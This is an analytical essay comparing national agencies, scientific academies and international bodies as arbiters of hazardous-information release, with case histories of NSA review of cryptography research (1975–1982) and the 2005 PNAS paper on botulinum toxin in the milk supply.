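# Who should judge the release of hazardous information: national bodies, scientific academies and international organisations compared

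## What a release decision involves and who might take it

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), and biosecurity researchers have since adopted it. Examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and an unpatched flaw in widely used software. The term does not cover false information, though that can also do harm.

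Anyone who holds hazardous information faces a release decision: whether to make it available, when, in what detail and to whom. Usually the holder decides alone, or together with an employer or a journal editor. Occasionally the people involved disagree, or a government objects, and the question goes to an arbiter, a body that settles the dispute by binding order or by advice that others follow. Since the 1970s, national agencies, scientific academies and international organisations have all acted as arbiters or come close to it, often with little guidance. The US National Academies report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that even in the life sciences, where editors had debated the problem for more than a decade, journals had no agreed guidelines on when to modify or refuse a paper.

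Bostrom distinguishes several forms of risk. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable adversary can develop without the details; sometimes knowing that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one dangerous possibility among the many already in print. An arbiter who removes details from a paper reduces the data hazard but does not reduce the hazard from an idea that is already out. A public quarrel over the paper may even make things worse, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment can infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom recalls *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a more serious case, in which American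 worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

### The options between publication and secrecy

A holder of hazardous information can publish it in full, keep it completely secret, or choose a course between the two, such as redacting it, restricting access, placing it under embargo or releasing it in stages. The holder can also combine these intermediate options.

Redaction means publishing a finding without the details that would allow its misuse. In 2013, researchers in California described what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, but kept the genetic sequence out of public databases because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. Lewis and colleagues think this may have increased the risk, because few laboratories could work on a treatment without the sequence. When other laboratories later received the bacterium, they found that existing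 antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. The danger was much smaller than the discoverers had believed, and the redaction had made this harder to find out.

Restricted access gives the full information only to vetted people or organisations. The US National Institutes of Health already handles human genetic data this way, and committees of its own employees screen requests. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) draws on that experience for pathogen data. Some participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted several tiers of access, so that the level of detail would depend on the reader's security clearance or legal mandate.

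An embargo is an agreed delay, usually to give defenders time to prepare. Software security depends on this practice. The finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix before publishing the details. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that search for software flaws, points out that this custom assumes that discoveries are scarce. Staged release widens the audience or the level of detail step by step. An AI developer might offer a new model to selected partners, then to paying customers some months later, and might eventually publish the model's parameters. That last step makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the release can't be reversed.

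Linux, the free operating system, provides a working example of a combination. Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* rules, the developers may hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that large users can prepare to install it. Someone who finds a flaw with the help of AI must instead treat it as public from the start, but must not publish the reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the flaw). The finder sends the reproducer to the maintainers privately if they ask for it.

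### What the judge has to estimate

Whoever decides needs at least a rough idea of how much the release would help defenders and science, how much it would help attackers, and how soon others would find the same information on their own.

The benefit is easy to undervalue, because people who would have built a countermeasure never learn what they missed. According to *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, a US National Research Council committee held that restricting information would make it harder for civil society to protect itself and would probably weaken security. The toxin episode fits that view. But the committee was discussing restrictions in general, and its view does not settle what to do with an unusually dangerous paper.

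Release helps attackers only to the extent that it adds to what they can already get. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which one piece is worth little while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover is worth most. Much also depends on who the attackers are. If the only plausible ones are a few sophisticated groups, an easily discovered fact can be released, because they know it or soon will, and defenders gain. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may never discover even an easy fact by themselves. Severity matters too. Lewis and colleagues compare the toxin with a 2001 Australian experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Misuse of the toxin would probably have meant a new weapon of terror, whereas the mousepox result raised the prospect of a smallpox virus that escapes the vaccine, so the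 case for disclosing it had to be much stronger.

Then there is rediscovery. Secrecy protects people only until someone hostile finds the same thing, and a simple model shows how much depends on the timing. Suppose that hostile rediscovery takes τ months on average and follows an exponential law. This means that the risk is constant: as long as nobody hostile has found the flaw, the chance that somebody will do so in the coming month stays the same. The secret then survives for t months with probability exp(−t/τ). If defenders need T months to get a fix in place, they finish first with probability

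exp(−T/τ).

If T is six months and τ is 12 months, the probability of finishing first is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If τ is 3 months, it is exp(−2), or 0.14. Six months is not a pessimistic assumption for a large organisation, since Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a fix for software on employees' computers can take longer than that to reach 90% of the machines. For a 90% chance of finishing first, τ has to be about nine and a half times T, or nearly five years for a six-month fix.

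The discovery rates of independent groups also add together. If four groups would each need a year on average, the first to succeed would take three months on average, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.61 and 0.14.

Some data on τ exist for software. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that independent parties had reported 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws more than once, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Lbath and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 5.7% of the flaws finders keep secret are rediscovered each year. Under the exponential law, that corresponds to a τ of roughly 17 years, and a fix that took six months would come before rediscovery 97 times in 100. On these numbers, a 90-day embargo looks very safe.

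They no longer describe flaws that AI tools can find. The Linux rule is based on the security team's experience that several researchers find such flaws at once, often on the same day. A contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion among open-source software maintainers, explained that a friendly researcher who runs the same tool sends the maintainers a duplicate report, but if a criminal runs it, attacks begin while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret. In the same discussion, Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that perhaps a third of the project's valid security bugs are now reported more than once.

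None of these figures quite measures the τ of the formula, though, because they count friendly researchers, who file reports, and miss hostile finders, who do not. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had identified 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI help in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the rate for all flaws. This gives some reason to think that hostile rediscovery lags behind friendly rediscovery, but the evidence is weak. The figure covers flaws that are already public, so we can infer little from it about what happens during an embargo.

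The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. One plausible explanation is that several people are close to finding some flaws at the same time, while most flaws go unnoticed for years. An average across both kinds can make an embargo look safer than it is for a particular flaw. Bagnall adds that AI tools make it easier to build an attack from a published fix, so it has become more important that everybody installs the fix at the same time. An embargo may therefore still be worth having to coordinate the fix, even if it no longer does much to keep the flaw secret.

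Some hazards have no fix, or none within decades. T is then so long that exp(−T/τ) is close to zero for any realistic τ, and an embargo only postpones the decision. The remaining choices are to share the information only with the few people who might develop a defence, to publish it and hope that openness speeds up the defence, or not to do the research.

### Why one holder's judgement is not enough

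Even if every holder makes these estimates honestly and carefully, the result can be bad when several people hold the same information, because any one of them can publish it and the others cannot take it back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose publication is harmful on balance, and each of N holders of the information has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it is beneficial. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 10%, this is 41% for five holders and 65% for ten. No holder needs to be reckless or selfish for this to happen. The decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and the most favourable of several estimates tends to be too high, for the same reason that the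 winner of an auction tends to overpay.

Bostrom and colleagues offer the hydrogen bomb as a possible real example. In the late 1970s probably four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Their one dissenting judgement was enough to make the information public, though Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is still an open question whether the staff were wrong.

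The result depends heavily on the assumption that the holders judge independently. If all five rely on the same mistaken expert, they err together, and the probability falls back towards 10%. Real cases presumably lie between full independence and shared error.

One remedy is for the holders to pool what they know before anyone acts. With an information hazard this can be self-defeating, since sharing the information may be what is in dispute. Another is for each holder to allow for the curse and demand a larger expected benefit before publishing. In the paper's model, where estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the right threshold is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four, but hardly anyone could work out such a number for a real case. The third remedy is deference, in which holders keep their own opinions but let a common procedure decide. Even an arbitrary procedure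 helps. If the tallest of the five holders decided for all, the risk of wrongful publication would drop from 41% to 10%. A majority vote is better still, since at least three of the five would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is under 1% on the same assumptions.

There is a good argument for an arbiter, within limits. Where no international rule applies, deferring to national law moves the unilateralist's curse to the level of governments, because the government with the most favourable view of a release will permit it. The curse works in reverse when each of several bodies can veto a publication, since the most fearful one decides and too little is published. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A vote among people with access to the papers would presumably have stopped the leak, which many people are glad happened.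 They reply that history may remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and that the vote could include outsiders. But including outsiders is a poor answer for an information hazard, since they can hardly judge a secret they are not allowed to see.

Rediscovery makes all of this more urgent. Each person who independently finds the information could also publish it, so N, the number of potential publishers, grows while the original holder is still deciding.

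### Three kinds of arbiter and six tests

A national body is an agency, advisory board or court that acts under the law of one state. A scientific academy is a self-governing society of leading researchers that advises governments and the public and sometimes publishes journals. An international organisation is a body that states create by agreement and that acts within the mandate they give it.

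Whether any of them is fit to settle a given release decision depends on six things:

- Authority: whether the body can order a holder to wait or redact, or gives advice that holders follow in practice. A body that can do neither adds one more opinion and leaves the unilateralist's curse as it was.
- Technical competence: whether its members can tell what the finding makes possible, for defenders as well as attackers.
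- Access to threat intelligence: whether it knows what security services know about who might misuse a finding and how able they are. Much of this is secret, and it is the best available evidence on hostile rediscovery.
- Independence: whether it can give either answer without gaining or losing by it.
- Speed: whether it can decide before rediscovery makes the decision pointless.
- Reach: whether its decision in fact affects all the people, organisations and countries that hold the information or soon will.

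The formula can account for the arbiter's speed. If work on a fix cannot begin until the arbiter has ruled, the time for the ruling adds to T. With a six-month fix and τ = 3, a two-month review cuts the defenders' chance of finishing first from 14% to 7%. With τ = 12, the same review cuts it from 61% to 51%, a smaller proportional fall. A slow, thorough committee may therefore be a good arbiter for some hazards but not for others.

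It is hard to pass all six tests at once. Security services hold the threat intelligence, but they usually have a stake in the decision. The US government uses a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether its agencies should report a software flaw to the developer or keep it secret for their own use. Herr and colleagues explain that the likelihood of rediscovery is an important factor in that choice, so the agencies estimate τ for a flaw they may want to exploit themselves.

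Even within one country, a review body may not see every dangerous paper. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, including the two disputed papers on H5N1 bird flu. Some people think the number is low because dangerous papers are rare, and others think most of them never reach the board. The National Academies could not tell which was true, because nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors reject or alter for security reasons. A committee also tends to see a paper late, after its authors have discussed the results at conferences and with colleagues.

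### RAND's attempt to structure the judgement

Most release decisions never come before an arbiter, so a holder's own procedure matters a good deal. The Meselson Center, the biosecurity group of the American research organisation RAND, has written one for its own projects and offers it as a model to other institutions. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) builds the procedure around two forms with 26 questions in all.

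A project's lead researcher fills in the shorter form, which takes less than half an hour, along with the research proposal. It covers what hazardous information the work might produce, who could exploit it, how bad the harm would be, and what benefits would be lost if the work did not go ahead or the results stayed private. A researcher who expects no hazard can skip the detailed questions. The longer form is due within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint. The team completes both forms again at the end, before publication, to catch hazards that nobody foresaw.

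In the longer form the researchers score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5; the likelihood scale is an adaptation of the one that US intelligence analysts use. The averaged and adjusted scores place the project in a matrix of five rows and five columns, and each zone of the matrix has a default outcome:

| Risk group | Default outcome |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed with the research, no restriction |
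| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

For instance, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 is an intermediate risk, and the team would publish it in redacted form. The organisation's leaders treat the matrix as a starting point and weigh it against the written answers. In hard cases they can convene a review board of internal and outside experts. The board may recommend anything from full publication to abandoning the work, but the center makes the decision.

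Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix is least reliable for unlikely catastrophes, where a mistake would do the most harm. It puts a probability of 0.01% in the same row as one of 1%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They recommend calculating expected harm directly in such cases. Another weakness is that the matrix scores only the risks. Benefits are described in prose, which may well carry less weight in a meeting than a number on a coloured grid. Researchers may honestly answer "I don't know" to the questions about detecting misuse and tracing who was behind it, because research teams have little threat intelligence.

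The framework also lacks a route of appeal outside the organisation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further on appeals. It proposes that a named committee sign each decision to withhold something, and that a public log record that the restriction exists and when it will be re-evaluated. Anyone who contests the decision would get a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision.

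A good internal procedure lowers p, the chance that a given institution gets the decision wrong, but doesn't change N, the number of institutions deciding. If RAND's forms cut the error rate in the earlier example from 10% to 5%, and five institutions each applied them separately to the same finding, the chance of at least one wrongly publishing it would still be 23%.

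## Cryptography research, 1975 to 1982: a security agency seeks review before publication

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, was almost alone in working on advanced cryptography. Then university researchers began studying it and publishing their results. Their most important idea was public-key cryptography, in which one key encrypts a message and a different key decrypts it. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), compared this to a mailbox lock with two combinations. The owner gives everyone the combination for putting letters in and keeps the one for taking them out, so strangers can send the owner secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key.

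Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, explained the agency's fears in a speech in January 1979. Academics might repeat its secret code-breaking successes, and foreign governments would then replace the ciphers it was reading. Academics might also discover principles that American code machines relied on, which would help others attack those machines. Redaction could have done little to prevent the first harm, because a government that learns its cipher is breakable can replace it without knowing how to break it.

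There was also a security case for publishing. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, points out that American businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, and that too much secrecy could leave the country less safe. Inman told Congress in 1980 that none of the academics' ideas so far were new to the government, and that he was worried about the next ten years. But if a few dozen people without access to secrets could rediscover the agency's work, researchers in other countries could presumably do so too.

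### Export law and the 1977 symposium

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about a symposium it was planning at Cornell University. He warned that the talks on cryptography could expose the speakers and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. His letter alarmed speakers including Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers, who were to present work on public-key cryptography.

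The IEEE went ahead, and the government did nothing. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The letter still had an effect at Stanford. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) recounts that the university's lawyers told a graduate student it might not pay a student's legal defence costs, though it would pay a professor's. The student's adviser gave the talk instead.

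Meyer's warning had some basis in the export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations put cryptographic devices and unclassified technical data about them on a list of munitions, and exporting either required a licence from the State Department. Violators risked up to two years in prison. Since foreigners read journals and attend conferences, an official could treat publication in the United States as export.

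It was doubtful that the government could constitutionally do this. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser, Frank Press, that the regulations violated the First Amendment insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought that a review system with precise rules and proper safeguards might be constitutional. Inman disagreed with them about the existing rules, and no court decided the question. In a 1978 case about missile parts, an appeals court upheld the regulations, but only by reading them narrowly.

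Inman also said in his 1979 speech that he knew of no limit on publishing such work inside the United States. If he was right, export control gave the agency no veto over a journal article. The export rules still left researchers unsure of the law, and the House Committee on Government Operations called them a "vague but constant threat". Such a threat probably deters cautious people with good lawyers more than anyone else, so it is a poor way to single out dangerous papers.

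### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the NSA a much firmer power, but only over patent applications. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can face a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed.

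George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order in April 1978 for a cipher device. The order gave no reasons or end date and did not explain how to appeal. It was also hard to obey, because Davida first heard of it by telephone while students waiting in his office listened, and his department had been sending the technical report to anyone who asked. He now had to name the recipients.

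Around the same time, the NSA obtained an order against a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which Carl Nicolai and his partners wanted to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the Patent Office lifted the order against Davida's work in June and the one against Nicolai's in October.

Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already in the open literature. He made the decision on the Nicolai order himself. The agency's reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler, and Inman thought that in case of doubt one should "err on the side of national security". Under that rule, one reviewer's doubts can be enough to block release, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, where one person's decision is enough to cause it. The order also created an attention hazard. Inman complained that the inventors' publicist was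 using it as an advertisement, arguing that if the NSA wanted to suppress the scrambler, it must be worth buying.

The agency then began requiring a board of its most senior staff to approve any new order. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

The act has a gap because it applies only when somebody seeks a patent. Inman conceded that there would have been no secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal instead. Most orders were not aimed at outsiders. About 3,500 came up for renewal each year, but in 1979 the Patent Office imposed only 43 on applications that had arrived without classification markings.

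The safeguards for those few outsiders were weak. An inventor could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but the House committee counted only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945. It also found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

### Research grants and the power to classify

Most academic cryptographers depended on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, which could have given the NSA another way to control their work. In April 1977 two NSA officials told NSF officials that a presidential directive put all cryptographic work under the NSA's control. The NSF officials had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none that covered research. They agreed to let NSA staff comment on the technical quality of grant proposals, but would not accept an unexplained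 recommendation to reject one.

The arrangement broke down in the summer of 1980, when Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key system. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had concluded that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Inman gave the journal *Science* a different explanation for the letters, though both may be true. He said the NSA wanted to start funding research itself, and these looked like good proposals to begin with.

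In August an NSF official told Adleman by telephone that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When pressed, the official called it an "interagency matter". Inman rang the next day to offer NSA money, which Adleman did not want. Adleman asked what would happen if the agency decided to classify his results and he refused, and he doubted that he would get due process.

The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography. The NSF gave Adleman his grant in December 1980, on condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused the same condition. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and saw no need to do more. Rivest got his grant in September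 1981, after the university and the NSF agreed on different wording.

Grant conditions mattered because the power to classify was otherwise narrow. Under President Carter's 1978 order on classification, officials could not classify private research that drew on no secret information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. They also could not classify basic research with no clear relation to national security. The NSF had lost the authority to classify anything and could only refer results to an agency that had it. President Reagan's order of April 1982 extended to grantees the duty to protect potentially secret findings, so researchers now had to make the first judgement about their results, though they would not normally know which foreign ciphers the NSA was reading.

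### The power the agency did not have

Inman told *Science* in 1978 that he would like an authority similar to the one over nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category, Restricted Data, for information on making or using atomic weapons and on the nuclear material for them. Lawyers call such information "born classified" because it is secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private person works it out without government money or access to secrets. The category covers the whole subject, so nobody has to decide that a given finding is dangerous.

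The government tested this power in 1979, when it sued to stop the *Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, although the article drew on public sources. A newspaper then printed similar information, and the government asked the judge to lift the ban. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the ban had been constitutional. Even under the strongest secrecy rule in American law, the government had only delayed publication, because the court's order bound the magazine and its staff but not other people who could assemble the same facts.

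Cryptography had no equivalent. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified, and warned that regulation or agreement might give them that status if Congress did not get involved. Inman's proposals were more moderate than the comparison suggests. In his 1979 speech he proposed that any restriction cover only a central core of critical information, that the government bear the burden of proof in court, and that people who lost money be compensated promptly. The Invention Secrecy Act, which he was already using, lacked several of these safeguards.

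### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman asked for a dialogue with the universities, and the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF funded the group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz, and Davida, who represented the IEEE's Computer Society. Werner Baum, who had headed Davida's campus when the secrecy order came, was chairman, and Michael Heyman, a law professor at Berkeley, cochairman. The other members came from the professors' association and from engineering, computing and mathematical societies.

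The group never sought security clearances, so it could not examine the NSA's evidence. Schwartz suggested that it provisionally accept on faith that open cryptography might sometimes endanger national security. In May the members voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint before publication. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed that meeting, objected that few of the members knew any cryptology and compared the group to biologists assessing physics research. As an arbiter, the group was therefore weak on threat intelligence and, if Deavours was right, on competence.

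The members sensibly rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each one promptly with any request for changes, deletions or delay, and explain the request as far as it could. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors could decline to take part, and could publish regardless of what the NSA requested or the committee advised.

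Only Davida dissented. He argued that one could not separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems, and he had told Congress that microprocessors could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed.

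### Whether the voluntary review worked

When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It saw security problems in two and resolved both with the authors' agreement. Two years later Pierce declared the system a failure. He wrote that researchers disliked it as an intrusion on academic freedom and that those it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it, a phrase he took from James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA. The agency had threatened to fall back on restrictive laws.

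"Ignored" is hard to reconcile with 46 papers in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Pierce was also arguing for a statute to replace the voluntary system, so the system's failure would support his case. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the review was still in operation, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that the system did not seem to have discouraged research in the long run. Davida's prediction of compulsory review had not come true by then.

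Voluntary review may have been harmless, but it was badly suited to stopping what the NSA feared most, a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough. Authors who submitted their work were likely to be the ones already willing to cooperate. If half of all authors submitted, a breakthrough would have an even chance of never reaching the agency, and if it did arrive, the agency could make requests but not block publication. The NSA also complained that the journal's referees would be reading the paper at the same time. Cryptographers in Europe had no reason to send the agency anything.

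Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship had mixed results. Pierce mentions an American press scheme in the First World War that largely failed because publications outside it printed the information its members withheld. A scheme that began in 1941 did better, with a narrow code that identified the types of military information to withhold. Cryptographers in 1982 had no such list, and a precise one would have revealed to foreign governments which research was sensitive.

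### The academy's panel of 1982

During the trial, the dispute widened from cryptography to American science. Reagan administration officials believed the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from open research and called for tighter controls. Discussions between the Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences led to a panel of 19 under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel published its findings as the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

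Unlike the study group, the panel had access to secret information. Its members received security clearances and three secret briefings from the intelligence services, and six of them attended two more at the highest level. The panel included Samuel Phillips, a former director of the NSA, and William Perry, a former senior Pentagon official. The Defense Department, the NSF and several scientific societies shared the cost. Given the panel's membership and its Defense Department funding, one might have expected it to recommend more secrecy.

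The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication. It argued that controls would slow research, make it harder to train scientists, and fail in the long run because information also leaked through channels beyond American jurisdiction. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy" because it thought a country protects itself better by staying ahead than by hiding what it knows.

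It did not rule out every restriction. The panel recommended leaving university research entirely free unless the technology in question met four conditions:

- it was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
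- the United States was the only source, or any other friendly country that could supply it had equally secure controls.

The last condition is in effect a test of whether others could rediscover the work, and it is probably the hardest to meet. Even when research met all four conditions, the panel wanted it classified only if it would demonstrably lead to military products soon. For the remaining grey area, the panel would let a funding agency see a manuscript for 60 days and request changes, while the university kept the right to publish.

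The panel doubted that the cryptographers' scheme would work in other fields. According to Wallerstein, who served on its staff, this was because cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, problem papers were rare, and one agency both understood the subject and used it daily. Biologists in 1982 had no equivalent of the NSA to which they could send a worrying result.

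These findings deserve weight because the panel saw secret evidence and still mostly favoured openness. However, the panel was considering an adversary that was one large state with its own laboratories, and the harm was a gradual loss of military advantage. A country can stay ahead of such a rival, but staying ahead helps less against a small group that needs only one dangerous recipe. The panel was not asked about that kind of threat.

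### The 1985 directive and its standing

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made much of this thinking federal policy. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must use classification, unless a statute provides otherwise. Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* still describes it in much the same way.

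The directive was in one respect more liberal than the panel, because it had no intermediate category for papers that an agency reviews but does not classify. As a presidential instruction, it binds federal agencies but gives no guidance to a company or journal that holds a dangerous finding.

Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed NSDD-189 in 2001, and no later president appears to have revoked it. Newer policy has turned to controls on foreign involvement in research. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) relies on NSPM-33, a memorandum from President Trump's first term that keeps openness as a goal but directs agencies to guard against foreign interference, for instance by requiring researchers to disclose conflicts of interest. The strategy also includes closer tracking of who receives federal research money and a ban on fundamental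 research funding for high-risk entities, such as companies on a list of Chinese military firms. According to the Association of American Universities, Congress's defence act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon funding to universities that conduct fundamental research with listed foreign institutions.

Such rules govern who may take part in research and who may fund it. An American scientist may therefore be barred from working on a problem with a listed laboratory but free to publish the solution, which that laboratory can then read.

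## A paper on the milk supply, 2005: an academy publishes against a ministry's advice

In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences advised the government on when to restrict research. In 2005 it had to decide whether to publish a potentially hazardous paper itself. Its journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), had accepted a study by Lawrence Wein, a business professor at Stanford, and his graduate student Yifan Liu. They had modelled what might happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply, and they proposed safeguards. The study was mathematical, so any hazard lay in its analysis.

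### The request and the delay

PNAS planned to publish the paper online on 30 May. Shortly before then, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), asked the academy to stop it. He called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, objected to its detail on vulnerable points and dosage. The journal took the paper off its schedule on 27 May. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called the request unprecedented. The NSA had made comparable requests of cryptographers since the early 1980s, but it did so under a procedure that both sides had discussed beforehand, and HHS and PNAS had no such procedure.

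The department seems to have learned of the paper by accident. According to a CBS News report from the time, *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, the academy had given advance copies to journalists, some of whom called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for comment, and the FDA alerted HHS, its parent department. But in the same report, Wein recalled discussing the work the previous autumn with officials from HHS, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security, and with the dairy industry. He said an HHS official then asked for the paper, he sent it, and when he heard nothing he assumed there was no problem. If he was right, the department had months to object and did not.

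On 30 May, while the academy was holding back the paper, Wein set out his argument in the *New York Times*. The academy had no say over what he wrote elsewhere. FAS (2005) noted that the manuscript was also "widely circulated" by then. The delay therefore did little to reduce the idea hazard and not much more to reduce the data hazard.

Academy officials met officials from several government agencies to discuss the paper, and learned that pasteurisation had improved since the attacks of September 2001, so the country might be safer than Wein and Liu had estimated. PNAS published the paper on 28 June, four weeks late. McCook, in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*, quotes the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, as saying that the text appeared "as originally accepted". HHS still disagreed. Its spokesman said that the consequences could be dire and that HHS, not the academy, would have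 to deal with them.

Wein himself thought the journal had been right to wait and listen.

### The president's reasons, and the objections to them

Alberts explained the decision to publish the paper in an accompanying editorial. He argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from it about how much toxin to use, and that any other information in it that might matter was already available on the web. He also saw a benefit in publication. Many of the government's food protection guidelines were voluntary, and the public and the state governments could press for full compliance if they knew of the danger.

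This is an argument that the paper added almost nothing to the risk. One can also defend publication while admitting that it adds some. That same month a commission of scientists and former security officials, convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued that openness in unclassified research matters so much to national security that it is worth the risk of helping adversaries. This second position is harder to refute with a single dangerous detail, but it is less useful to an editor deciding on a particular paper.

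Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association attacked the claim that terrorists would learn nothing new. In the Institute of Medicine's workshop record, *Addressing Foodborne Threats to Health* (2006), he argued that Alberts had too narrow an idea of who might be reading, because disturbed or malicious people in the United States also copy what they see in the news, and the story had appeared in more than 500 newspapers. This is the attention hazard again, which Alberts's test of what is already on the web does not measure. Detlefsen's industry had money at stake, and he also counted frightened customers who stop buying milk among the harms. Much of the press coverage he complained of was about the government's attempt to stop the paper.

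Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, thought everyone was taking the paper too seriously. Wein had warned in the *New York Times* that hundreds of thousands of people could die. Leitenberg and a colleague, George Smith, concluded that he might have overstated the consequences by a factor of a billion, which would leave no expected deaths. They mainly disputed his assumptions about how easily terrorists could obtain the toxin, and they wanted scientists to rebut the paper in public. The *Times* declined their reply because it did not run rebuttals on its opinion page. If they were right, the alarming part of the paper was false, so much of the paper was not an information hazard in the strict sense. The more likely harm was then that the government would spend money on the wrong threat.

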